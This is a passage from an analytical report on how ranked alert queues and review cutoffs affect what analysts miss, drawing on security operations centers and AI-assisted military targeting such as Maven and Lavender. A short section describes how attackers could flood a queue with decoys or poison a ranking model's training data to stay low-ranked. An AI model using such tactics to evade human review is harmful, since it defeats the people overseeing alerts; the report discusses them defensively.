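None of the people in these studies were reviewing alerts, and the results differed with how much they could see when they decided. People choosing from titles and snippets favored the first result, but those who had opened a hotel's page or a paper's abstract showed no sign of this preference. Analysts also see a short row in the queue before they open the full record. If the same pattern holds for alerts, rank should matter most when analysts close alerts from the row alone or after a glance, and least when they open the full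 record and investigate.

Telling analysts to clear the queue should weaken the bias, because they no longer have to choose between competing items, which is where the bias showed up most clearly. But it could also encourage quick glances, which strengthen the bias. Training may help too. An imagery analyst has learned what a launcher looks like from above and can check the detector's output against that knowledge, while a student searching for an unfamiliar fact has little except the ranking to go on. But .edu subscribers differed only slightly from everyone else, which suggests that expertise may not help much, at least in deciding what to open.

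Accountability could weaken or strengthen the effect of rank on judgment. Students lost nothing by clicking the wrong link, whereas an analyst may have to explain a mistake. Fear of that should make analysts look harder, but it also gives them a reason to agree with the software. Dismissing a real alert is harder to defend if its score was 0.95 than if it was 0.55, so the safest course for the analyst is to follow the score in both cases.

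Alert consoles often display the score or severity level itself. People using a search engine can usually infer only from the order that the first result is rated higher than the rest. An analyst who sees "0.95" beside a blurry shape can also see how highly the system rated it, and the number looks like a probability even when it isn't one.

True alerts are harder to recognize near the bottom of the queue because they are rare there. Suppose an analyst sees evidence that is 20 times as likely to appear with a true alert as with a false one. If 1 percent of alerts near the bottom are true, that evidence raises the chance that the alert is real to only 17 percent. Near the top, where perhaps 20 percent are true, the same evidence raises it to 83 percent. An analyst who has closed hundreds of false alarms from the lower ranks will expect another one. This expectation may be accurate on average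 and still cause the analyst to miss a real alert, especially if they stop reviewing as soon as the image looks ordinary.

Time pressure probably adds to this. In the NBER emails, the first paper's advantage in views was 25 percent in July and August, when academics may be less busy, and 37 percent during the rest of the year. This is only weak evidence, because the difference between the two periods is within the margin of error and concerns opening papers rather than judging them.

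In the example shift, four analysts open 480 of 2,000 alerts and reach 41 of the 100 true ones, about 22 in the upper half of what they read and 19 in the lower half. If they recognize 90 percent of true alerts in both halves, they find 37. If distrust of low ranks cuts recognition to 60 percent in the lower half, they find 31. Analysts would therefore miss 6 true alerts because of the bias, a serious loss, but they miss 59 because of the cutoff. The bias would matter more relative to the cutoff if the team found a way to read further down, because more of the true alerts it opened would have low scores.

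A direct test would show analysts the same alerts at randomly assigned positions and with randomly assigned scores. A team could run this as an exercise on old alerts whose answers it knows, which would keep false scores out of the live queue. It would have to vary position and score separately, for example by putting an alert marked 0.95 at position 400, to learn which one affects analysts' judgment. About 200 true alerts in each condition would give the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in recognition from 90 to 80 percent. The exercise also needs false alerts, because an analyst who trusts the top of the queue too much will confirm some of the false alerts there.

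## Alert queues in cybersecurity operations centers

Security operations centers are the best place to study ranked alert queues in use, because their analysts review alerts as their job, unlike the students and shoppers in studies of list position, and some centers have let researchers examine their records. Most of these records come from organizations describing their own queues or products. They contain information about what analysts did with the alerts they handled, but much less about the alerts nobody reached.

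### How an alert reaches an analyst

A center collects alerts from network monitors, software on individual computers, cloud services and other tools. A central system removes duplicates, groups alerts that seem to belong to the same event, and assigns priorities. Many centers divide their analysts into tiers. In the arrangement Ndichu and colleagues describe, tier 1 analysts make the first decision on each alert, tier 2 analysts investigate the alerts that tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and search for hidden intruders. An escalated alert may therefore wait in a second queue, which has its own limit on review time.

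Sophos, a company that monitors the networks of many customers, gives its analysts a prioritized list of alerts. According to *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025), analysts put any alert that looks like a real threat in an investigation, which goes to the customer with advice on what to do. They close the others as benign. In six months of data, 161,886 alerts went into 30,194 investigations, about five alerts each.

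Analysts mostly accept the order the software gives them. Freitas and colleagues found that users kept the default order in 97.4 percent of 354,403 sessions in Microsoft's incident queue. Those users may not have started at the first row and worked down, since someone can keep the default order and still scroll to a familiar machine name.

Less is known about the alerts left over at the end of a shift. At Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research laboratory, analysts marked alerts "closed" if they were harmless or "promoted" if they needed more attention, and promoted about 5 percent. Some alerts stayed open. Kavaler, Hudson and Bierma, in *Exploiting Time and Subject Locality for Fast, Efficient, and Understandable Alert Triage*, left these out of their data because there were too many possible reasons why an alert had stayed open. This made sense for predicting analysts'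 decisions, but it makes the queue look fully reviewed.

### Four years at one center

The most detailed record comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 115.6 million detections that the center's network monitor made between 2018 and 2022. They call every detection an alert, although software handled many of them automatically.

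NCSA has more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine. Parts of its network are open to outside researchers, so both legitimate users and attackers connect from all over the world. Its figures may therefore not apply to a company behind a strict firewall. They also cover only one monitoring tool, so the team's full load was larger.

The monitor produced about 134,700 detections a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. By then the center had improved its rules and installed a router that automatically blocks the addresses behind certain detections. The table shows what caused the detections in the second period. Its last column, calculated from the study's figures, shows the number left each day after automatic blocking.

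| Cause | Detections | Share | Left per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.37% | 0 |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.91% | 7,840 |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% | 5,922 |
| Total | 14,429,534 | 100% | 13,764 |

The researchers counted an attempt as failed only if the router had blocked it. Other attempts fall under "unknown", along with false alarms and perhaps some successful attacks that nobody noticed.

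A *benign trigger* is a correct detection with a harmless explanation. Outside firms testing the center's defenses caused 2.7 million of them, logging failures caused 2.6 million, and partner organizations' websites hosted at the center caused most of another 1.4 million. Yang and colleagues describe an interview study in which 18 staff members of security centers complained about the number of alerts but not about false positives. A later study, based on interviews with 20 staff members, found that most so-called false positives were benign triggers. An analyst who recognizes the center's own scanner can dismiss its alert without opening it, so local knowledge probably affects which alerts analysts open as well as how they judge them.

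The share of true alerts depends on what the team is looking for. At least 27 percent of the detections were true if the team wanted to know about every attack, but only 0.01 percent were true if it wanted to know only about successful ones. The lower figure is misleading as a daily average because the 1,114 true detections behind it came from three attacks in 578 days, and 1,101 of them came from one attack. Without that attack, about one in 1.1 million detections would be true.

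Nine people could not have read all the remaining alerts. If all nine had reviewed alerts for six hours a day, every day of the week, they would have had 14 seconds for each one. At 3 minutes per alert, they could have read 1,080 a day, or 8 percent of the total, and reading them all would have taken about 115 people. These figures assume that analysts read alerts one at a time, but they can dismiss many in bulk.

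The order of the queue matters more when an attack sets off fewer alerts. If the team had read 1,080 alerts in random order on the day of each attack, it would almost certainly have opened at least one of the 1,101 from the largest attack. The chance would have been about 66 percent for an attack that set off 12 alerts and about 5 percent for one that set off a single alert. The center did catch the single-alert attack, in which an insider used its computers to mine Bitcoin. It had written a rule to detect mining after an earlier incident, and the rule fired once on a day with 24,921 detections.

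The largest attack shows that even a conspicuous group of alerts can wait for hours. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an intruder entered a database server through an account with no password. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning other machines. An analyst recognized the attack and cut the server off at 7:11, almost three and a half hours after the first alert. By then the server had set off 1,100 alerts, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine in four hours.

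Older incident reports from the center, going back to 2002, also suggest that staffing affects when attacks are discovered. Attacks began on every day of the week, but staff discovered them most often on Mondays and least often on Sundays, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning. Day staff may have been handling work left by a smaller night shift, although users are also more likely to notice and report problems during working hours.

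Ordering the alerts better would not have helped with every attack. Staff found seven of the 11 successful attacks from 2018 to 2022 through the monitor. Users or other sources reported the remaining four, which included stolen credentials and a small number of phishing emails.

### Closing alerts automatically

AACT, the system Turcotte and colleagues built at Sophos, predicts whether an analyst would place an alert in an investigation. It uses data on what analysts did with similar alerts over the past day, week and month, both for the same customer and for all customers. Two alerts are similar if they report the same kind of behavior or, within one customer's network, involve the same user or machine. The model also uses how recently that kind of alert last appeared. If the predicted chance is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert before any analyst sees it. It ranks the other alerts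 by score and shows analysts the main reasons for each score.

Over six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61 percent of them. To check its accuracy, Sophos sent analysts a sample of the alerts AACT would have closed. From these, the researchers estimated a false negative rate of 1.36 percent, which they say amounts to less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. If 13.5 percent of alerts deserved investigation, as in the six-month dataset, AACT would have wrongly closed roughly 5,700 alerts across all customers. For all but two of the mistakes found in the sample, the same security event had also set off other alerts that AACT judged correctly.

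Both exceptions came from alerts that analysts had mislabeled. Because AACT learns from analysts' decisions, it can repeat their mistakes on a large scale. If analysts dismiss low-ranked alerts too quickly, AACT could learn to close similar alerts before anyone sees them. People can catch this in the sample, but only if they judge the sampled alerts more carefully than they judged the originals.

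The idea of reusing past decisions is older. Analysts at Sandia often promoted a whole group of related alerts at once, so Kavaler and colleagues calculated what would happen if analysts inspected every second alert on a subject and software copied each decision to the next one. This would have halved the work and caught 97 percent of the alerts that analysts had promoted. That figure includes the alerts people would still have read, and the software would have missed about 6 percent of the promoted alerts in the half it handled.

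Automatic closing saves time only if analysts would otherwise have handled those alerts. This seems to have been the case at Sophos, since its analysts typically labeled an alert within 1 to 16 minutes of its arrival. A team that never reaches its lowest-ranked alerts, like the one in the example shift, would read the same alerts as before, and the rest would be recorded as closed instead of unread.

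### Ranking incidents

The July 2026 study by Freitas and colleagues takes a different approach, ranking incidents without learning from analysts' decisions. Microsoft's system describes each incident by features such as the detectors that fired, the attack techniques involved and any important machines affected. It then adds up a score for each feature:

feature score = rarity × repetition × expert adjustment

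Rarity is log[(N + 1) ÷ (n + 1)], where N is the number of incidents in the past 30 days and n is the number that had this feature. Each time a feature repeats, its repetition score rises by less than the time before. In an incident of average length, a feature that appears ten times counts 2.5 times as much as one that appears once, and a repeated feature never counts more than 3 times as much. Security researchers can multiply a feature's weight by anything from 0.1 to 2. They mostly use this to lower the weight of rare features that mean little.

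In the comparison with experts' choices on 1,000 live queues, the full system placed 92.8 percent of the experts' picks in its top ten. Ranking by number of alerts placed only 46.7 percent there, and the basic formula placed 78.6 percent. Adding only the expert adjustments to the formula raised its share to 90.3 percent. Another organization could copy the formula, but Microsoft has not published the adjustments.

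The researchers also looked at what analysts opened. The system's top ten incidents drew 5.8 percent more interactions than the ten that severity order would have put first. Among incidents on only one of the two lists, those chosen by Microsoft's system drew 56.3 percent more. But analysts were seeing Microsoft's order, so those incidents were nearer the top of the screen than the others. Position bias alone could produce such a gap, and the researchers say the figures don't show a causal effect, so the experts' blind choices are much better evidence.

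### How much has been tested in real centers

Few systems have even this much field evidence. The May 2026 survey by Ndichu and colleagues covers 87 core studies of ways to filter, rank, group or explain alerts, and only a small subset tested a method in a working center. Of the survey's six representative studies of ranking, four used simulated queues or simulated analyst feedback, and two used alerts from real organizations. The six were chosen from 26, so they don't give the exact share for the whole field. Research on filtering looks stronger, since four of its five core examples count as field evidence.

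The survey and several of the filtering studies share some authors. Survey coauthors who had not written those studies graded them, but nobody repeated the grading independently.

Tests on simulated attacks can make a method look better than it is. On a public set of such attacks, AACT removed 95 percent of the alerts and missed 9 percent of the malicious ones. A much simpler rule, based on how often each kind of alert had been malicious, removed the same share and missed 12 percent. Turcotte and colleagues note that the public data were far less varied than Sophos's own, which had already gone through several rounds of filtering. A center whose tools already remove the obvious noise can expect a smaller reduction.

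### Do attacks hide among low-severity alerts?

In the DEDALE test by Uetz and colleagues, sorting alerts by severity left most of the true alerts outside the top tenth of the queue. At NCSA, the intruder scanned the network on five days about a month before breaking into the database server. Each scan set off an alert, but none attracted attention. Such scans were so common that a single one gave analysts little reason to look further.

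Neither case shows that analysts should review low-severity alerts first. Suppose a queue has 9,500 low-severity alerts, 6 of them true, and 500 high-severity alerts, 4 of them true. Most of the true alerts have low severity, but a high-severity alert is still almost 13 times as likely to be true. A team with limited time should therefore read the high-severity alerts first, even though it should expect to miss most of the attacks.

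The results from Microsoft's live queues are also easy to overstate. Sorting by severity put about half of the experts' picks in the top ten and left out nearly as many. But an urgent incident can miss the top ten because severity has only a few levels and many other incidents share its rating. Missed attacks also don't always start with a low rank. Yang and colleagues mention the 2013 breach of the retailer Target, where alerts fired before the attack and the security team failed to act on them. This example shows that people can overlook a real alert, but it doesn't show how severe the alerts were rated.

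Companies that sell ways of combining weak alerts have a commercial interest in claiming that these methods work. Ndichu and colleagues report that documentation for products from Splunk, one such company, describes large reductions in alert volume, but that independent, peer-reviewed evaluation is limited. Even if the queue is shorter, some of the removed alerts may have pointed to real attacks.

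### Flooding and gaming a queue

NCSA's incident reports include cases in which attackers flooded the network with traffic (a denial-of-service attack) to distract staff from a break-in. Yang and colleagues list this tactic among the reasons for long delays in discovery. They don't count how many of the delayed cases involved a flood, and most of those cases date from before 2011, when the center had fewer staff and poorer logs.

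A sudden peak in detections may occur without an attacker creating it. In early 2022, security firms testing NCSA for a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, set off about 2.5 million detections. Sophos also sees sudden peaks when a rule is badly configured or the system fails to remove duplicates.

An attacker who knew the ranking rule could flood the queue with fewer false alerts. In the example shift, 2,000 extra false alerts with ordinary scores roughly halved the number of true alerts reached. If the attacker could produce decoys that outranked everything else, 480 would fill the shift. Grouping alerts is an obvious defense, since an analyst can handle 480 alerts from one machine as a single incident. But grouping works less well against decoys from many addresses, and it discards details. NCSA's monitor combined many scans into single alerts without listing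 the machines scanned, so the researchers could initially identify the target for only 52 percent of detections.

Freitas and colleagues warn that an attacker could also try to stay low in the queue by avoiding the features that raise an incident's score, or by flooding the system's training data with a rare feature so that it no longer looks rare. By their formula, a feature found in 100 of a million incidents would lose half its rarity weight if it appeared in 10,000. An attacker would find it hard to produce that many incidents across Microsoft's customers unnoticed, and the company monitors for such shifts and can restore an earlier version of the model.

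Turcotte and colleagues think AACT is at low risk of this kind of manipulation because an attacker would have to keep setting off alerts that analysts judge benign, and skilled attackers would rather avoid detection altogether. The argument is reasonable, but it comes from the system's developers and isn't a test. An attacker might also exploit analysts' existing habits, for example by behaving like a scanner whose alerts they already close. Outsiders would seldom know which alerts those are, but an intruder who had been inside the network for some time might find out.

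## Ranked detections in military and intelligence centers

Some security operations centers have published counts of the alerts they received, blocked and closed. Military and intelligence centers publish almost no such counts, and press reports about them use "ranking" for three different activities. Analysts rank detections to decide which images to check. Planners rank nominated targets to decide what to strike first. Counterterrorism officers rank people or old case files to decide whom to investigate.

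| What is ranked | Ranked by | What a low rank leads to | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections awaiting review | Confidence | Analysts may never look | University experiments, descriptions of software |
| Nominated targets | Importance | A later strike, or none | Press reports with unnamed sources |
| People or case files | Suspicion or risk | Nobody investigates | Official reviews after an attack, leaks |

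A report that software ranked targets therefore reveals little about how analysts get through their detections.

### Missile sites on the Chinese coast

The most detailed public test of ranked detections in satellite imagery is a 2017 university study, *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*. Marcum, Davis and colleagues searched for air-defense sites along China's southeast coast. These sites typically have four to six launch pads in a ring, and the ones used to train the detector were up to about 250 meters across, so they are far easier to spot than a single launcher beside a tree line.

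The researchers trained a detector on 94 sites elsewhere in China and ran it over about 88,600 square kilometers of imagery, cut into 19.7 million overlapping squares. Of these, 9,278 passed the threshold of 0.99. Software merged neighboring hits into 2,079 candidate sites. Candidates detected in more overlapping squares ranked higher. Reviewers went down a ranked list for each of ten areas and accepted or rejected each candidate with a key press.

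For comparison, three students experienced in analyzing imagery searched the coast by eye. The table gives their time, adjusted to the area the detector covered.

| Reviewers | Method | Average time | Sites found, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 students with some experience | Searching by eye | 57 hours | 12, 14 and 15 |
| 4 novices | Ranked candidates | 42 minutes | 11, 14, 15 and 15 |
| 2 experts | Ranked candidates | 43 minutes | 15 and 15 |

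The novices were about 81 times as fast as the students and found the same share of sites, around 86 percent. In 42 minutes, a student searching by eye would have covered about 1 percent of the coast.

Everyone who used the ranked list missed the same site, though all three students searching by eye found it. The detector had given the site a score of 0.99999, but it flagged only one square there. The clustering software discarded isolated detections, so the site never reached the reviewers.

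The novices also rejected real sites that were on their screens, missing 5 of their 60 combined chances to recognize one. One person made four of those misses. The novices spent an average of 1.2 seconds per candidate. Marcum and colleagues had given reviewers a key for going back, because people who review at this speed easily start repeating the same keystroke.

Nobody ran out of time, so the study had no effective cutoff. It shows how much a detector can shrink a search, but not what a team would miss by stopping halfway down the list. The count of 16 also includes only the sites that people have found. The researchers knew of 14 beforehand, and the students discovered the other two.

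### Moving real sites up the list

Two of the same researchers studied this coast again with a new team in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020). They estimate that a detector that is right 99 percent of the time still makes about 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometers of high-resolution imagery, and they worry that analysts who face so many errors will stop trusting the software.

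A newer detector cut the list to 354 candidates. The team then searched each candidate for the parts of a missile site, such as launch pads, missiles and launcher vehicles, and added the scores for those parts to the candidate's own score. The last column of the table is calculated from the length of each list.

| Method | Candidates | Average rank of the 16 sites | Average rank in random order |
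|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 detector | about 2,100 | 139.9 | about 1,050 |
| Newer detector | 354 | 62.8 | 177.5 |
| Newer detector plus parts | 354 | 15.9 | 177.5 |

A perfect order would put the 16 sites first, with an average rank of 8.5. For a team with limited time, the lowest-ranked site matters more than the average. If the 16 sites have an average rank of 15.9, their ranks add up to about 254. The other 15 sites must account for at least 120, so the lowest-ranked site can be no further down the list than about position 135. A team that reviews 135 candidates would reach all 16 sites. With an average of 62.8, one site could be last on the list, and only a team that read all 354 candidates could be sure of reaching it.

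Cannaday and colleagues also used the parts to discard candidates altogether. One version left 55 candidates and kept all 16 sites. Another left 26 but lost one site. Keeping that last site therefore meant 29 extra reviews, which would take one analyst about half a minute at one second each but almost ten hours at 20 minutes each.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work elsewhere, because the team tried more than 200 combinations of parts and methods for discarding candidates, then reported the ones that did best on the same 16 sites. A fairer test would use sites on another coast or in a country that builds them differently. *Spatial Fusion* also credits the 2017 detector with locating all 16 sites, although reviewers in 2017 saw only 15. Both statements are true if "locating" refers to the detector's raw output, but analysts can confirm only the sites they are shown.

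### Detections on a map

The reviewers in these experiments had a list, while analysts using Maven Smart System, the American military's main software for this work, validate yellow detection boxes in a map-based interface. The ranking algorithm CSIS describes in Maven ranks the aircraft and other assets that could carry out a given strike. The description doesn't include an order in which analysts should review the detection boxes.

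A detection box awaiting validation is still an alert, even if it has no rank. Whether an analyst looks at it depends on which part of the map is open and which filters are on, and these may matter as much as rank does in a list.

In the example shift, the team works down a ranked list, reviews 480 of its 2,000 alerts and reaches 41 of the 100 true ones. If the same alerts are spread evenly over 40 map sectors and the analysts clear one sector at a time without a filter, they get through between nine and ten sectors and reach 24 true alerts, no more than in random order. They review every box in the first sector, including those with scores of 0.10, but never reach a box with a score of 0.95 in the eleventh.

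If the analysts hide every box below 0.50, they get through almost 19 sectors and reach 35 true alerts. This threshold helps on the map because low-scoring boxes take up review time there, but it changed nothing in the list. A threshold of 0.77 would let the team cover all 40 sectors and reach the same 41 true alerts as the list.

Real analysts choose sectors deliberately. Their orders may direct them to an airfield or a port, where a find is worth more, so the map could work better for a team that knows where to look. But then the orders, as well as the detector, affect what the team misses. If each user can set filters, an analyst who takes over a colleague's screen may also not know that it hides everything below a certain score.

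Language models may add another way for analysts to miss a detection. CSIS cites Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who said that these models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. An analyst who reads a model's summary instead of the individual detections won't see the ones it leaves out, and those detections won't have a low rank to show that they were passed over.

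Putting all the data on one screen may increase review capacity more than any change in the order of alerts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that people used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. In a 12-hour shift, 3 percent is about 22 minutes, enough for seven reviews at 3 minutes each. If gathering data took only half the shift, the same person could do 120 reviews. Cukor's percentages are an estimate, but the consolidation is well documented. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" military data-analysis systems.

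### Ranked targets in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that Palantir's Maven system, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, had proposed hundreds of targets while planners prepared the attack. Maven also gave the targets' coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Post attributed this to two people familiar with the process. The Pentagon didn't immediately respond to the Post's questions, and spokespeople for Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment.

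Other outlets repeat the same newspaper's claim, including The Decoder in *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, so their articles add no further evidence. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* adds that commanders can generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance.

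Importance, like severity, does not account for how likely a target is to be real. Ranking by importance alone therefore makes sense only if someone has already checked that each target is what it seems to be, and detections would go unread at that earlier stage.

According to CSIS, more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. American forces had hit 5,500 by March 11, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 after a month, but it is unclear whether that includes Israeli strikes. If it doesn't, the United States struck about 460 targets a day in both periods.

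These figures count only the final output of the process, so they omit targets that planners considered and rejected, and any launcher in a detection that nobody read. They do limit what effect the ranking can have had on the first day. If Maven proposed hundreds of targets and the military struck more than 1,000, many of those struck must have come from other sources or been added later. There may have been enough aircraft and missiles for the whole list, in which case the ranking affected when the military struck each target but excluded none.

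Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. When a system is built for that purpose, there is less reason to track what it misses.

### A thousand targets a day, then five thousand

Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that the system's capacity rose from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after it incorporated language models. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, speaking anonymously for the book, also told her of a fivefold gain in speed.

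"Processing" a target could mean that the software produces a location and a label, or that a person has checked them. The strike rate in Iran was less than a tenth of the 5,000-a-day capacity, so either most of that capacity went unused or "processing" includes many objects that nobody attacked.

The time available for each target depends on the number of checkers, which isn't public. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the output of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people each worked 12 hours a day, they would have about 14 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day and just under 3 minutes at 5,000. Defense One (2026) raises the concern that faster deployment of AI threatens to overwhelm planners' ability to validate the data.

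Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first and was later won over. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them.

The anecdote concerns only one targeter and the items he opened. At five seconds each, he could accept 720 targets an hour, compared with 20 at three minutes each, so fast clicking may leave very few items unread. But if 98 percent of the targets were correct, accepting all 5,000 in a day would let through 100 errors unless someone caught them later. He might also not notice if the detector got worse. His habit resembles trust bias, except that he seems to have trusted the system as a whole, regardless of each item's rank.

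Marcum and colleagues' novices had the opposite task. Nearly all their candidates were false, so they could press "reject" without thinking, and their likely mistake was to dismiss a real site. The error a hurried reviewer makes depends partly on which answer is usually right.

### Confidence scores without rules

In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson observes that there is limited doctrine, or official operating guidance, for handling confidence scores and uncertainty. An analyst who sees a score of 0.62 may have no rule for deciding whether it is high enough to redirect a satellite, mention the object in a report or nominate it as a target. Pierson thinks organizations without such rules fall back on manual review.

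A score that is good enough for one purpose can also be useless for another. Pierson notes that analysts often need to know only whether an object is a tank or a truck. For targeting, it can matter whether the tank is a T-72 or a T-90, two Russian models. A score of 0.95 for "tank" doesn't show which model it is, so a queue ranked for analysts could mislead the people who choose targets.

Pierson argues that analysts still scan far too much imagery by hand, and that machine detection should be the default, with any manual scanning justified as an exception. She doesn't conclude that the military should slow down; in her view, the United States has enough oversight but too little working technology.

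Manual review also has a cutoff, and it may be worse. According to CSIS, drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody watched any of the footage. An image that no analyst opens has no score, so a team that works by hand knows even less about what it is missing than a team with an overfull queue. The search results from the Chinese coast also support Pierson, since searching by eye for 57 hours found no larger share of the sites than using a list for 42 minutes.

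But the two methods missed different sites. The software discarded one that was obvious to all three people who searched by eye, and a center that had stopped manual scanning would have had no way to find it. That is a reason to keep some manual scanning as a check on the software, though hardly a reason to scan everything. It is also a reason to write the missing rules about which scores to ignore before analysts depend on the detector's output. After that, they have to choose on every busy shift, and without guidance their choice depends on how much time is left.

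### A flagged file in Manchester

On May 22, 2017, Salman Abedi killed 22 people with a bomb at a concert in Manchester. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had investigated him in 2014 and closed his file the same year. In December 2017, David Anderson, a lawyer who reviewed MI5's handling of the case for the British government, reported that the service had searched its more than 20,000 closed files by computer for signs that someone had become active again. Abedi's file was among a small number that the search picked out for a closer look. The meeting to discuss them was set for May 31, nine days after the bombing.

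The search ranked Abedi's file high enough to be flagged, but the file then had to wait for a scheduled meeting. If a group meets once a month, a newly flagged file waits about two weeks on average and up to a month. A higher score doesn't shorten the wait unless someone can call a meeting early.

An earlier meeting might have changed nothing, because its purpose was to decide whether to look at these people again, and a new investigation would have needed time to find anything. The public inquiry under John Saunders put more weight on a different failure. It concluded in 2023 that MI5 had missed a significant opportunity in the months before the attack, because an officer who had read relevant intelligence didn't act on it quickly enough.

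The public knows this much about the case only because the attack succeeded. Nobody outside MI5 can say how often a flagged file waits for a meeting and turns out to be harmless, so outsiders can't tell from this case whether the delay was unusual.

### Lavender and the demand for targets

Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that Israel's Lavender system rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants, and that it had at one point marked up to 37,000 people. Abraham published their accounts in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. One officer described constant pressure to supply more targets and said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when too few people had a high enough rating.

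The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Outsiders have no records to check either account.

If the officer's account is right, the number of targets wanted determined the cutoff instead of review capacity. A shortage of analysts raises the effective cutoff, so real objects go unreviewed, while demand for more targets lowers it and lets weaker cases through. Both can happen at once, because a team that must deliver more targets without more staff has less time for each.

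Responsible Statecraft writes that Israeli forces largely ignored Lavender's "10% false positive rate". Abraham's sources were describing a check of a sample of people the system had marked, which found that about a tenth had been marked wrongly. In statistics, a 10% false positive rate would mean that Lavender wrongly marked a tenth of all the people in Gaza who weren't militants, or roughly 200,000, far more than the 37,000 it reportedly marked.

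An average like that applies only to the cutoff used to measure it. Suppose 90 percent of the first 1,000 people on a list are correctly identified, and a lower cutoff adds 500 more, of whom 60 percent are correctly identified. The share of correct identifications falls only from 90 to 80 percent, but the number of people wrongly marked rises from 100 to 300, twice the 150 that a commander relying on the original sample would expect.

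### What outsiders can't see

None of these public accounts gives the figures needed to work out an effective cutoff for a military or intelligence center, including how many detections Maven makes in a day, how many people validate them, and how long each validation takes. It is also unclear which filters are on by default, and whether a box that nobody has validated by the end of a shift stays on the map, disappears when new imagery arrives, or passes to the next team.

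Some of this secrecy makes sense, because an adversary who knew which scores or areas analysts neglected could hide launchers accordingly. There is less reason to withhold totals, such as the share of detections that analysts validated over a year. That figure would give little help to someone hiding a launcher, and a legislature could use it to judge whether review was keeping up with collection.

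The centers themselves could measure much more if their software logs what people open. For a map, the log would have to record which areas were on the screen, at what magnification and with which filters, to distinguish a box that an analyst ignored from one in an area that nobody viewed.

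## Ways to get lower-ranked alerts read, and what they cost

If review capacity stays the same, every low-ranked alert that analysts open takes the place of a higher-ranked one. A team can have good reasons to make that trade, and it can calculate beforehand what it would lose. Most of the calculations below use the example shift, in which four analysts read the top 480 of 2,000 alerts and reach 41 of the 100 true ones.

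### Reserved places

The simplest method is to set aside some reviews for alerts drawn at random from below the cutoff. Suppose the team sets aside 48 of its 480 reviews per shift. Analysts then read the top 432 alerts and a random 48 of the other 1,568. The alerts at positions 433 to 480, which they would otherwise have read, include about 3.6 true ones. The random 48 include about 1.9, so analysts find about 1.7 fewer true alerts per shift.

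In return, every alert below the line has a 3 percent chance of being read. If an intruder sets off one low-scoring alert a day, the chance that an analyst opens at least one of them within 30 shifts is about 61 percent, compared with zero under strict ranking.

The random draw also lets the team estimate how many true alerts its ranking misses. After 20 shifts, analysts will have read 960 randomly drawn alerts and found about 38 true ones. The team can then estimate that 4 percent of the alerts below the line are true, give or take 1.2 percentage points, or between 43 and 82 true alerts on a typical shift. Tax authorities face the same choice between audits that recover the most money and audits that show how much tax people fail to pay. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) tries to serve both purposes with one set of audits at the US Internal Revenue Service.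 It gives about 975 returns as the random sample needed for a 3 percent margin of error.

A random draw is most useful when the ranking is bad and nobody knows it. *CT0* (2026) tested a model's ranking on 1.59 million security alerts, sorted into 47,064 groups, with time to review a quarter of the groups. The model's top quarter contained only 6.0 percent of the groups linked to an attack. Sorting by the number of alerts in each group captured 42.4 percent, and a random order would have captured about 25 percent. Under the model's ranking, a group below the cutoff was about five times as likely to be linked to an attack as one above it, so even a small random draw would have exposed the problem. The model was given little information besides the type of alert and a rough count, so the result is weak evidence about models that are given more.

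Drawing alerts at random can also help detectors that learn from analysts' decisions. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied insurers that investigate only the claims their model rates most suspicious. The model then gets no data on the outcomes of low-rated claims, and in simulations its estimates could settle on wrong values. The model appeared to learn correctly when the insurer selected claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted chance of fraud.

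Analysts should not be able to tell which alerts come from the draw. Otherwise their distrust of low ranks could make the estimate of what the ranking misses too low.

### Quotas

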